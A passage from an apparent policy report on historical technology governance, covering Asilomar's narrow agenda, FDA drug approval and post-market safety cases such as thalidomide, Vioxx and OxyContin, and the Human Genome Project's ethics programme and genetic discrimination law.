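The organisers of Asilomar limited the discussion to laboratory safety. They set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, and did not take up who should own the technology or how it might change society. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before* makes the related criticism that experts' self-policing is never enough to earn public trust, and notes that almost everyone at the meeting was a life scientist.

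Weapons were probably the most serious omission. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and sent scientists to Asilomar, but it was setting up a secret weapons programme that went on to engineer bacteria resistant to antibiotics. This work was very close to the first type of experiment Berg's committee had asked scientists to defer. The guidelines protected people from accidents but had no effect on a government that wanted to make a dangerous organism.

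Institutions also made decisions about ownership without waiting for a public debate. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the letter, and the resulting patents earned about $255 million. NIH did study patenting in *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977), but separately from its safety rules.

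Defenders of the narrow agenda argue that the participants had a few days to settle a question they knew something about. They had no special knowledge of arms control or patent law and no mandate to decide either. A wider debate might have ended without agreement, and a voluntary pause could not have lasted long unless people agreed. Legislators could change patent law later, but an escaped organism might be impossible to recall.

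This is a good defence of the meeting but a weaker one of the following decade. NIH brought lawyers and other outsiders onto the committee but did not widen its subject much. The Human Genome Project set aside money for ethical and social questions, but only from 1990, when the biotechnology industry was already well established.

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, outsiders to the field helped shape the rules for recombinant DNA research. In 1976 Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing on plans for such research at Harvard, and the city council then asked for a pause in the riskier work there and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The council appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended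 allowing the research under the NIH rules, with some additions, including a city biohazards committee and laboratory inspections. The council adopted the plan in February 1977.

Aidinoff and Kaiser credit this process with building public trust and helping Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. Clear rules may well have attracted companies, but so did two of the world's leading research universities. The board's report is stronger evidence for a different claim, that people without scientific training can learn enough to review and improve a technical proposal. But the report, too, dealt mainly with laboratory safety, so involving the public did not by itself put weapons or ownership on the agenda.

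## Drug approval: trials before sale and monitoring after it

American drug law requires a company to measure a medicine's risks and benefits, at its own expense, before selling it, whereas the biologists at Asilomar set precautions for risks that nobody had measured. The FDA judges the results, which give it far more evidence than a typical impact statement contains. It can also refuse permission to sell the drug, a power that the Office of Technology Assessment never had over the technologies it studied.

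### How companies came to carry the burden of proof

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. Nobody had tested the mixture on animals, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had broken the law only by calling the medicine an "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing alcohol, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

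Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But a drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not act on its application within a set period, normally 60 days, according to the agency's *Promoting Safe Effective Drugs 100 Years*. Companies had filed about 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

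One of them, filed in September 1960, was for thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women abroad took for morning sickness. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. The American application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. She thought the evidence was thin, and each time she declared the application incomplete, the 60 days restarted. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for months. She then asked the company, Richardson-Merrell, to show that the drug would not harm a fetus, but it could not. That November a German paediatrician linked thalidomide to babies with missing or shortened limbs, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

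The drug deformed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, according to an estimate quoted by the FDA. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives figures of more than 2,500 for Germany and 17 for the United States. West Germany had less than a third of America's population, so the United States would have had roughly 8,000 victims at the German rate. This comparison leaves little doubt that the delay prevented harm.

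Kelsey had not foreseen the deformities, although she had asked about the drug's use in pregnancy. She could withhold approval without knowing what was wrong with the drug, because the company had to show that the drug was safe. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, by contrast, an unforeseen harm does not stop a project.

The 17 American cases exposed a loophole in the law, which barely regulated experiments. Richardson-Merrell had given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors as experimental samples. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 required companies to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, and made researchers obtain patients' consent in most cases. They also ended automatic approval and required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, in addition to the proof of safety already required, as an FDA historian recounts. The new test of effectiveness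 had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and exaggerated advertising since 1959, and the scandal revived his stalled bill.

### From animals to the label

A company first tests a compound on cells and animals, looking for signs of poisoning, cancer or damage to a fetus. It then sends the results and a plan for human trials to the FDA, which has 30 days to object.

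In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find out what dose they can tolerate. In Phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works. Phase 3 usually involves between 300 and 3,000 patients. Researchers randomly assign each patient either to the new drug or to an existing treatment or placebo, and where possible neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so a large difference at the end is probably due to the drug. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 reaches the market.

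The company then applies for approval and submits its data, including individual patients' records. FDA statisticians often redo the analysis, and inspectors visit factories and some of the trial sites. After an initial 60-day check, the agency aims to finish its review in ten months, or six for a drug that may be a major advance. It weighs benefits against risks, so it accepts side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a hay-fever pill. If it approves the drug, it also settles the wording of the label, which lists the approved uses, the doses and the known dangers, with the most serious in a black-bordered "boxed warning". Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other uses.

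The developer must produce nearly all of this evidence, and advocates of an approval agency for AI want AI developers to have the same duty. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) cites estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial, meaning one designed to support approval. The public gets knowledge that no government would have paid for on this scale. But the company with the most to gain also designs the trials, and FDA reviewers can only object to its choices. It may compare its drug with a weak rival or choose patients who are unlikely to suffer harm.

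### What 3,000 patients cannot reveal

If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none suffers liver failure, the true risk may still be above zero. If each patient has a probability *p* of liver failure, the chance that one patient avoids it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 3,000 do is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before the chance of seeing no cases falls below 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

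For any large number of patients *n* with no cases, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a million people go on to take the drug, as many as 1,000 of them could suffer liver failure, even though nobody in the trials did. That is a ceiling and not a forecast, and the true number could be zero. Rarer harms are more likely to escape notice:

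| True rate of the harm | Chance that 3,000 patients include no case | Expected cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2 percent | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 percent | 1,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37 percent | about 330 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74 percent | 100 |

Troglitazone, a diabetes drug that the FDA approved in 1997, followed this pattern. About 2,500 people had taken it in trials, some with abnormal liver tests but none with liver failure. Dozens of later users died of liver failure, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2000.

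The number of patients in a trial often overstates how many took the drug. If half of 3,000 patients receive a placebo, only 1,500 have taken it, so a harm that none of them suffers could still affect as many as 1 in 500 users, rather than 1 in 1,000. Even fewer may take the drug long enough to reveal a slow harm. E1, an international guideline from 1994, covers long-term drugs for conditions that are not life-threatening. It suggests giving such a drug to about 1,500 people in total before approval, but to only 100 of them for a full year. If a harm takes a year to develop and none of those 100 shows it, the true rate among long-term users could still be 3 percent.

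Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that later users resemble the people in the trials. Companies often exclude pregnant women and frail patients who take several other drugs from trials. The rule also applies only to harms that someone would recognise. Doctors would quickly notice something unusual about liver failure in a healthy person, but not about a heart attack in a 68-year-old.

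### How often new dangers appear

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32 percent) had at least one safety event after approval: a withdrawal over safety, a new boxed warning or a public safety alert from the agency. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

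The 32 percent figure is based on official actions, not on the number of people harmed, and only three drugs left the market for safety reasons. It measures how often the FDA changed its mind about a danger, which is not quite how often it missed one, because many actions concerned risks that reviewers already knew about but had underrated, and because the count leaves out any harm that nobody has noticed yet.

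Psychiatric drugs had nearly four times the rate of safety events of the drugs in the comparison group. Biologics, which manufacturers make from living cells, had about twice the rate, as did drugs that went through accelerated approval. Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, allows a company to rely on a substitute measure, such as a shrinking tumour, and to confirm the real benefit later, as BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains.

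Drugs that the FDA approved just before its review deadline also had about twice the rate. Staff may have rushed those decisions, or the applications may have been difficult ones that would have taken until the deadline anyway. Speed alone doesn't seem to be the problem, because drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate, though those may have been the easy cases.

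Of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA granted accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020, 36 (69 percent) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. That share is not comparable with Downing's 32 percent, because most of the actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings. Six of the drugs received new boxed warnings and two left the market. A patient with advanced cancer might reasonably accept those risks.

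### Rofecoxib: a disputed signal

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, went on sale in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause ulcers because they block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach. Rofecoxib mainly blocks the other enzyme, COX-2. Before approval, an FDA reviewer wrote that it would take a larger database to determine whether the drug raised the risk of heart trouble.

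Results from a larger trial, VIGOR, came out the following year. Merck had assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen. Those on rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach problems, but 20 of them had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so nobody could rule this out, and Merck pointed to other trials in which rofecoxib had looked no worse than a placebo. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80 percent of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

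The article on VIGOR reported only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. The journal's editors later criticised the omission, and the academic authors replied that the other three had happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. Merck and the FDA took until April 2002 to agree on new label wording, which described the heart data but did not include a boxed warning.

A trial testing whether rofecoxib prevents growths in the colon ended the dispute. Of its 2,586 patients, 46 on the drug had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, by which time about 20 million Americans had taken it.

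The yearly rates in that trial were about 1.5 percent with the drug and 0.8 percent without it. Among a million similar people taking rofecoxib for a year, that difference comes to about 7,000 extra cases. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is uncertain because it applies risks from a few studies to millions of very different users. Senior FDA officials had attacked an earlier version of it. In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 to let the drug back on the market, but Merck never brought it back.

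This danger was well above the 1-in-1,000 ceiling. It stayed hidden because heart attacks are common at the age when people develop arthritis, so doctors had no reason to blame a painkiller when a patient had one. Only a comparison between large groups could reveal the excess, and nobody had required Merck to run a trial to make one. A reviewer named the harm before approval, and it became visible in a trial in 2000, but it didn't end until 2004.

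### OxyContin: harm outside the trials

The FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, in December 1995. Its maker, Purdue Pharma, intended patients to take it every twelve hours. The main controlled trial in patients with chronic pain lasted two weeks. The drug relieved pain, and nothing in the results caused alarm.

The approved label stated that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". No trial had tested this belief. People looking for a stronger effect soon found that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once.

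Purdue's sales representatives meanwhile told doctors that fewer than 1 percent of patients would become addicted and encouraged them to prescribe the drug for common complaints such as back pain. Sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to about $1.1 billion in 2000. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug as less addictive than other opioids, and the company and three executives paid about $635 million.

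*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2022), by Abby Alpert, William Evans, Ethan Lieber and David Powell, estimated OxyContin's effect on overdose deaths by comparing states with different prescribing rules. Five states required doctors to prescribe opioids such as OxyContin on triplicate forms. Purdue expected the forms to deter doctors, so it marketed the drug less in those states, and in the years after the launch they received about half as much of it per person as other states. Their overdose death rates had been higher than elsewhere before the 1996 launch, but grew much more slowly over the next twenty years. Heroin and fentanyl caused most of the later deaths, so the study does not show that OxyContin killed those people directly, but it is good evidence that the drug's launch and marketing started much of the epidemic.

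Even a two-week trial of 30,000 patients would not have revealed this harm, because people in a trial take the tablets as directed, under supervision, and no sales representative is pressing their doctors to prescribe them. Trials also leave out people who were not prescribed the drug, such as a teenager who finds the bottle in a relative's bathroom. The FDA knew that oxycodone was addictive, since the government already listed it among the most tightly controlled legal drugs, but the agency misjudged how a new tablet and an aggressive sales force would change the number of people using it and the ways they used it. Users came up with crushing the tablet themselves, so assessors faced a small-scale version of the difficulty they have with general-purpose technologies.

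The FDA removed the claim about abuse in 2001 and added a boxed warning. In 2010 Purdue replaced the tablet with one that is hard to crush. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but many users switched to heroin, and heroin deaths rose fastest in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. A hard-to-crush tablet would probably have done much more good in 1996, before so many people were dependent.

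### Monitoring and its legal powers

Post-market surveillance began with written reports. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the FDA, and companies must report serious, unexpected ones within 15 days of learning of them. Doctors don't have to report anything, and most side effects go unreported. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, so they can suggest that a drug causes a side effect but seldom show how often. They work best for striking events such as liver failure and badly for heart attacks.

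When the data on rofecoxib (Vioxx) arrived, the FDA in most cases had to negotiate with a company to get a label changed or another study run. Its main threat was to withdraw approval, which would also take the drug away from patients it helped. In 2007, largely in response to Vioxx, Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act. The act lets the agency order label changes when it learns of a new danger, require further studies, and restrict how doctors and pharmacists supply a risky drug.

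The Act also required the FDA to search health records actively. The resulting system, Sentinel, lets staff query the insurance claims and medical records of many millions of people. They can, for example, compare heart attack rates among users of two painkillers without waiting for anyone to report a case. But Sentinel can't assign patients to drugs at random, so if doctors give the newer drug to sicker people, that drug will look more dangerous than it is. Insurance claims also don't show tablets that a patient sells or a relative takes, so Sentinel would be a poor way to detect another problem like OxyContin's early.

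Required postapproval studies have become routine. Of 110 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. These studies matter more than they used to, partly because faster routes to approval often involve fewer and shorter trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. But a company that is already selling its drug has little reason to hurry. Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in 2017 that companies had not started about a fifth of one group of these studies five to six years after the FDA imposed them.

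*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, is the best test of the 2007 Act so far. They extended Downing's kind of count to 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 and found later safety actions for 130 of them, or 23 percent. Safety problems have had less time to emerge in the newer drugs, so the lower share doesn't prove that drugs have become safer.

It is fairer to compare only each drug's first five years on the market. In that period, the FDA acted on 21 percent of the drugs it had approved before the Act took effect and 14 percent of those it approved afterwards. The fall could be due to chance, and even a real fall could mean either safer drugs or weaker monitoring. Among drugs with an action in those five years, the median delay fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, which suggests faster detection. But an analysis that included all the drugs and accounted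 for their characteristics found no clear difference in timing.

Withdrawal remains slow when a company resists. The FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on sale until 2023. Congress has since allowed the FDA to require that a confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

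### The cost of waiting

All these failures involve drugs that the FDA should have stopped or restricted sooner. Its critics worry more about good drugs that arrived late or never arrived. The patients harmed in these cases are hard to identify, because nobody knows whom a missing drug would have saved. Officials may have to explain to Congress why they approved a dangerous drug, but they seldom have to justify delaying a good one.

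The best-known attempt to measure this cost is Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced about 40 new medicinal compounds a year in the decade before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman, an economist, built a statistical model from data on the earlier years. It predicted no such fall, so he concluded that the amendments had caused it. He found little sign that the amendments had reduced the money wasted on ineffective drugs. He estimated that they cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on all prescription drugs would have.

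Defenders of the law replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that many of the lost drugs would have been minor variations on existing ones. Other countries also saw fewer new drugs, so in 1978 Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of American law from a worldwide slowdown. They found that research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but only threefold in Britain. This suggests that Peltzman was partly right, but that his before-and-after comparison overstated the law's effect.

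Later evidence gives less support to his claim about ineffective drugs. The amendments also required the FDA to review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 30 percent) ineffective. Patients had paid for these for decades, and some had presumably taken them instead of something that worked.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared when drugs reached patients in Britain and America, and in the early 1970s popularised the term "drug lag". One of his examples was practolol, a British heart drug that he estimated could save 10,000 American lives a year. From 1974 British doctors reported that it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and the manufacturer soon withdrew it from general use. American caution spared people those injuries, but Americans also waited years for related drugs that do save lives after a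 heart attack.

The lag has since largely disappeared. AIDS activists protested outside the FDA in 1988, and faster procedures followed. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that the FDA's median review in the previous decade took 322 days, compared with 366 in Europe and 393 in Canada. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the quicker reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed value of each drug, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the faster reviews were worth the risks.

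Quicker reviews don't shorten the trials themselves, which take years, or reduce the trial costs that lead companies to abandon some drugs. *Changing What We Ask Of The FDA* (Rangan, 2026) notes that only about 5 percent of roughly 10,000 rare diseases have an approved treatment. The essay, from a free-market think tank, proposes requiring only a basic safety check for drugs sold to private buyers, and a full review of effectiveness for drugs that public insurance pays for.

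The 5 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because for many rare diseases nobody has found a promising treatment for the FDA to delay. Safety is also hard to judge without considering benefits, since almost any effective cancer drug would then look unsafe. Companies would have less reason to run large trials if they could sell drugs without them. Doctors and insurers would then lack the evidence they now use to decide whether a drug is worth buying. The proposal makes most sense for fatal diseases with no treatment, where a patient loses little by trying a drug that fails.

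### One trial instead of two

The FDA moved towards its critics' position in 2025 and 2026. For decades it had generally asked for two pivotal trials, although since 1997 Congress had allowed it to accept one with supporting evidence. In February 2026 the commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's centre for vaccines and other biologics, announced that one trial would become the default.

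In their article, Prasad and Makary present the statistical case for two trials, then reject it. A useless drug has about 250 chances in 10,000 of passing one trial by luck, but only about 6 in 10,000 of passing two. They argue that this difference matters less than it used to, because researchers now understand how most drugs act on the body and can check for biological changes as well as better health. They add that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one, and that reviewers could examine a single trial more closely.

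A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, half of which work, and a trial correctly detects a working drug 90 percent of the time. If each drug must pass one trial, 450 working drugs get through, along with about 12 useless ones. If each must pass two, 405 working drugs get through and almost no useless ones. The second trial therefore blocks about 12 useless drugs and 45 working ones, and it adds years to the process. The balance changes if most candidates are useless. If only 100 of the 1,000 drugs work, the second trial blocks about 22 useless drugs and 9 working ones.

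These figures concern whether drugs work, but a second trial also adds patients in whom a rare harm might appear. If each trial gives the drug to 1,500 people and none suffers a particular injury, the injury's true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 500 after one trial, but only 1 in 1,000 after two. Under revised draft guidance from June 2026, a company may still need a larger, longer or additional trial to collect enough safety data, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). How much protection is lost will depend on how often reviewers require this.

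The FDA's new default of a single pivotal trial for most drugs is close to its recent practice. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one had been the most common number of studies supporting a new approval since 2017. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, told Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, that more than half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supporting evidence. He thought the other factors in the article were reasonable but wanted more detail, particularly about the promised improvements in post-market surveillance.

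Others objected to how the agency had made the decision. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, called it "very dangerous" for two officials to change the review process through a two-page article. Richard Pazdur, who had spent 26 years at the FDA and briefly ran its drug centre, said he had received a press release that already quoted him, with a request to "just agree to it", according to BioSpace's *‘Just Agree to It’*. He left in December 2025, partly over the policy. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports that in September 2026 the leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

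The FDA has also tried to shorten the earlier stages. In June 2026, as part of a wider plan called Operation TrialBlazer, it told companies that they had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first human trial requires, and that leaving out the excess could save 6 to 12 months (FDA, 2026). The agency is pushing to phase out animal tests, according to Fierce Biotech's *Makary’s FDA reforms ‘continue to move forward’ despite leadership turmoil*, and has begun merging its separate systems for reports of side effects. AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises* cautions that some of Makary's changes existed only in press releases and podcasts.

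Makary resigned in May 2026. His temporary successor, the lawyer Kyle Diamantas, backed away from some policies that Makary had announced in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. By then the one-trial default was already in the draft guidance, on which public comment closed in September. On 30 November the health secretary named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner, and some analysts expect no permanent commissioner before President Trump's term ends (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). An acting commissioner may therefore have to decide whether to finalize the guidance.

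## The ethics programme of the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 as a fifteen-year American effort to map and read all human DNA, at a cost of about $3 billion. Unlike the companies whose products the FDA judges, the project had nothing to sell. It would produce information that anyone could use, and no regulator had to approve it first. Instead, the project spent a small share of its own budget on studying its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI).

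### A share of the budget

The idea for the programme came from James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA and regretted it. In autumn 1988 he took charge of the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). When a reporter asked about ethics at a press conference, he said that he would set aside part of the budget for it. Eric Juengst, the first chief of the resulting programme, writes in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that Congress had not asked for this and that the subcommittee that funded NIH was as surprised as the biologists were.

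The announcement may have been less spontaneous than it looked. *A Conjunctural Analysis of the Origins of ‘Embedded ELSI’* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) points out that a bioethicist had asked for such funding at a congressional hearing that year, with Watson present. The recombinant DNA dispute had also left Watson worried that public alarm would lead to needless regulation. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who later chaired the programme's working group, reported that Watson said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She gave this account after resigning in a dispute with Watson's successor, and people who had worked closely with Watson thought his commitment was sincere.

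The NIH first set aside 3 percent of its genome budget for the programme and raised this to 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, the other federal sponsor, had planned no such fund, but it contributed 3 percent after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. In 1993 Congress required the NIH by law to commit "not less than 5 percent". *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) puts the NIH programme's first-year budget at $1.57 million, a large sum for ethics research. But by 1993 the programme had paid out only a little over $10 million, which Juengst notes was about what one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received that year.

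Most of the money went on grants. Scholars proposed projects and panels of other experts ranked the proposals, as in laboratory research. The two agencies' joint working group, chaired by the psychologist Nancy Wexler, helped set priorities and created task forces on particular problems, such as health insurance. Its members were part-time advisers, and it had no research staff for its first few years.

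Nobody in the programme could stop, delay or redirect an experiment. The programme also did not examine whether the Human Genome Project was worth its cost. Juengst admits that the programme's design effectively ruled this question out, but thinks this may be right, because the project was poorly suited to fund an objective study of its own priority.

### The ELSI hypothesis

Watson and Juengst described the programme as an experiment with a hypothesis. As Dolan and colleagues state it, the "ELSI hypothesis" is that a formal set-aside within the science budget is the best way to produce informed policy about the science. Its supporters reasoned that scholars working close to the laboratories would hear about developments early, and that money guaranteed for years would build up a body of specialists whom legislators and doctors could consult when a problem arose.

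The usual alternative was a national commission. In the early 1980s, a presidential commission held public hearings on genetic screening and gene therapy and published recommendations under its own name. Juengst called his programme an "un-commission" because it supported many independent people, who might each influence a different decision, instead of one body that spoke for all of them.

The programme's obvious weakness was that it had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to anyone who did. Hanna (1995), a policy consultant writing for the Institute of Medicine, called it a possible "missed opportunity" for this reason. Grantees published in academic journals that legislators don't read, and nobody had the job of combining their results into advice. A House committee had reached much the same conclusion in 1992 and recommended a separate advisory commission.

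Hanna also thought grants were too slow, and used cystic fibrosis as an example. Scientists found the gene in 1989, which made it possible to test healthy people for whether they might pass the disease on, known as carrier testing. The programme invited proposals for studies of this testing in April 1991, and work began in 1992. That August the Office of Technology Assessment published a full report on carrier testing. By early 1993 the test had become much cheaper and more accurate, and much of the debate had died down. Hanna expected the studies to help counsellors but contribute little to policy.

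That forecast was too pessimistic. *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* reports that the studies were the basis for an NIH conference in 1997, and that two professional bodies then used the conference's recommendations in their guidelines for doctors. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who wrote the paper, both directed the programme and so have an interest in its reputation, but the sequence of events is easy to check. It also supports Hanna's complaint about speed, since the conference came eight years after the gene was discovered.

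Juengst's best example of the un-commission is a problem that was not on its original agenda. To find disease genes, researchers often study large families, and at a 1991 conference patients and scientists discussed how to do this fairly. They asked, for example, whether a researcher may recruit someone through a cousin, and whether journals should print a family tree that neighbours might recognise. A second meeting in 1992 found that research teams were drawing contradictory conclusions from the same federal rules. In 1993 NIH added a chapter on family studies to the guidebook it sends to every ethics review board in the country, and a patients' organisation turned the advice into a leaflet of questions to ask researchers.

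This influence was real, but it required persuading only researchers and the NIH office that supervises them. Decisions about insurance or employment belong to Congress, and on those issues no one clearly answered Hanna's question about who should turn research into policy. The working group had taken on part of the job, but it disbanded after a critical review in 1996. An advisory panel wrote in 2003 that the genome institute had "no mandate to oversee the development of policies". In 2022, Dolan and colleagues, whose own centre receives programme money, were still urging funders to settle who was responsible.

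### Genetic discrimination

The programme's clearest warning was that insurers and employers would use genetic tests against healthy people. A woman might learn at 30 that she carries a gene variant that makes breast cancer likely. Her health insurer could then drop her, or an employer could refuse to hire her, even though she might not become ill for decades, or at all.

The Office of Technology Assessment had discussed this worry in 1988, before the programme began. The working group made it a priority in 1990 and tried several remedies. In 1991 it asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, to apply the new Americans with Disabilities Act to people with genes that raise their risk of disease. The commission at first adopted none of the group's recommendations. Hanna still thought that advising another agency directly was perhaps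 one of the best uses of what the programme had learned. In 1995, after years of negotiation in which grantees took part, the commission largely agreed to the group's request.

The programme's task force on insurance argued in 1993 that nobody could draw a sensible line between genetic and other medical information, because most common diseases have both genetic and environmental causes. A ban that covered only genetic information would protect a woman with a gene variant linked to cancer but not a man with high blood pressure. The task force therefore recommended that everyone have basic health cover at a price that did not depend on their health. The Clinton administration put this into its health reform bill, which failed.

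After that, campaigners pursued the narrower ban. In 1995 members of the working group and a national breast cancer partnership published recommendations against the use of genetic information by health insurers, and Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill in the House. In 1996 Congress stopped employers' group health plans from treating a genetic test result as a pre-existing illness, which solved part of the problem but made the rest seem less urgent. Employers' groups and insurers said that existing laws were enough and that a new one would lead to lawsuits over a harm that hardly anyone had documented. The Senate passed a ban unanimously in 2003 and again in 2005, but House leaders did not bring it to a vote. Control of the House changed in the 2006 election, and the House passed the bill by 420 to 3 the next year. One senator then held it up until 2008, when it became the Genetic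 Information Nondiscrimination Act.

The law passed eighteen years after the programme began, but Congress had a bill before it for the last thirteen of those years. More research would probably not have shortened the wait by much, because the main obstacle was a few people who controlled the timetable.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars health insurers from using genetic information, including family history, to refuse cover or set premiums. Employers with at least 15 workers may not use it in hiring, firing or promotion and, with a few exceptions, may not ask for it. The Act does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. In most states a life insurer can refuse a woman because she carries a cancer variant, although Florida banned the practice in 2020.

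Life insurers defend this gap in the ban by arguing that if customers know their risks and insurers do not, people at high risk will buy more cover and prices will rise for everyone else. A small study funded by the genome institute gave this argument some support. In 2005, Cathleen Zick and colleagues reported on 148 people with a family history of Alzheimer's disease. Those who learned that they carried a gene variant linked to the disease were nearly six times as likely to change their long-term care insurance as those who were not told their result.

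Benowitz (2014), in *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment*, credits the programme's research with helping to bring about the Act, as do Boyer and McEwen, and Dolan and colleagues. All of them have worked for the programme or received its funding. The claim is still credible, because the health insurance part of the Act closely resembles the 1995 recommendations. The programme had less success with its broader idea. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which stopped health insurers from charging sick people more, came much closer to what the task force had wanted, but it grew out of a general campaign for health reform.

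Genetic discrimination has proved uncommon in health insurance and employment, the two areas the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 covers. Mark Hall and Stephen Rich compared states with and without their own bans on the practice and reported in 2000 that they had found almost no well-documented cases of health insurers using genetic test results in either group. This suggests that the bans did not explain the low numbers. However, few healthy people had taken genetic tests at the time, so insurers had little to use. Since the Act took effect, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has received a few hundred complaints under it in a typical year, less than 1 percent of all the complaints it receives.

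A large programme-funded study of screening for iron overload, an inherited disorder, also found no self-reported discrimination among the people it surveyed. But Karabin and colleagues note that the survey left out people who had declined screening. People who feared discrimination were probably more likely to decline.

Genetic discrimination is a bigger problem for people at risk of severe inherited disease. In a Canadian survey that Yvonne Bombard and colleagues published in 2009, about 40 percent of 233 people at risk of Huntington's disease reported some form of discrimination, most often by insurers. Family history was a more common reason than a test result. Most of this harm involved kinds of insurance that the American law does not cover.

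### Three later developments

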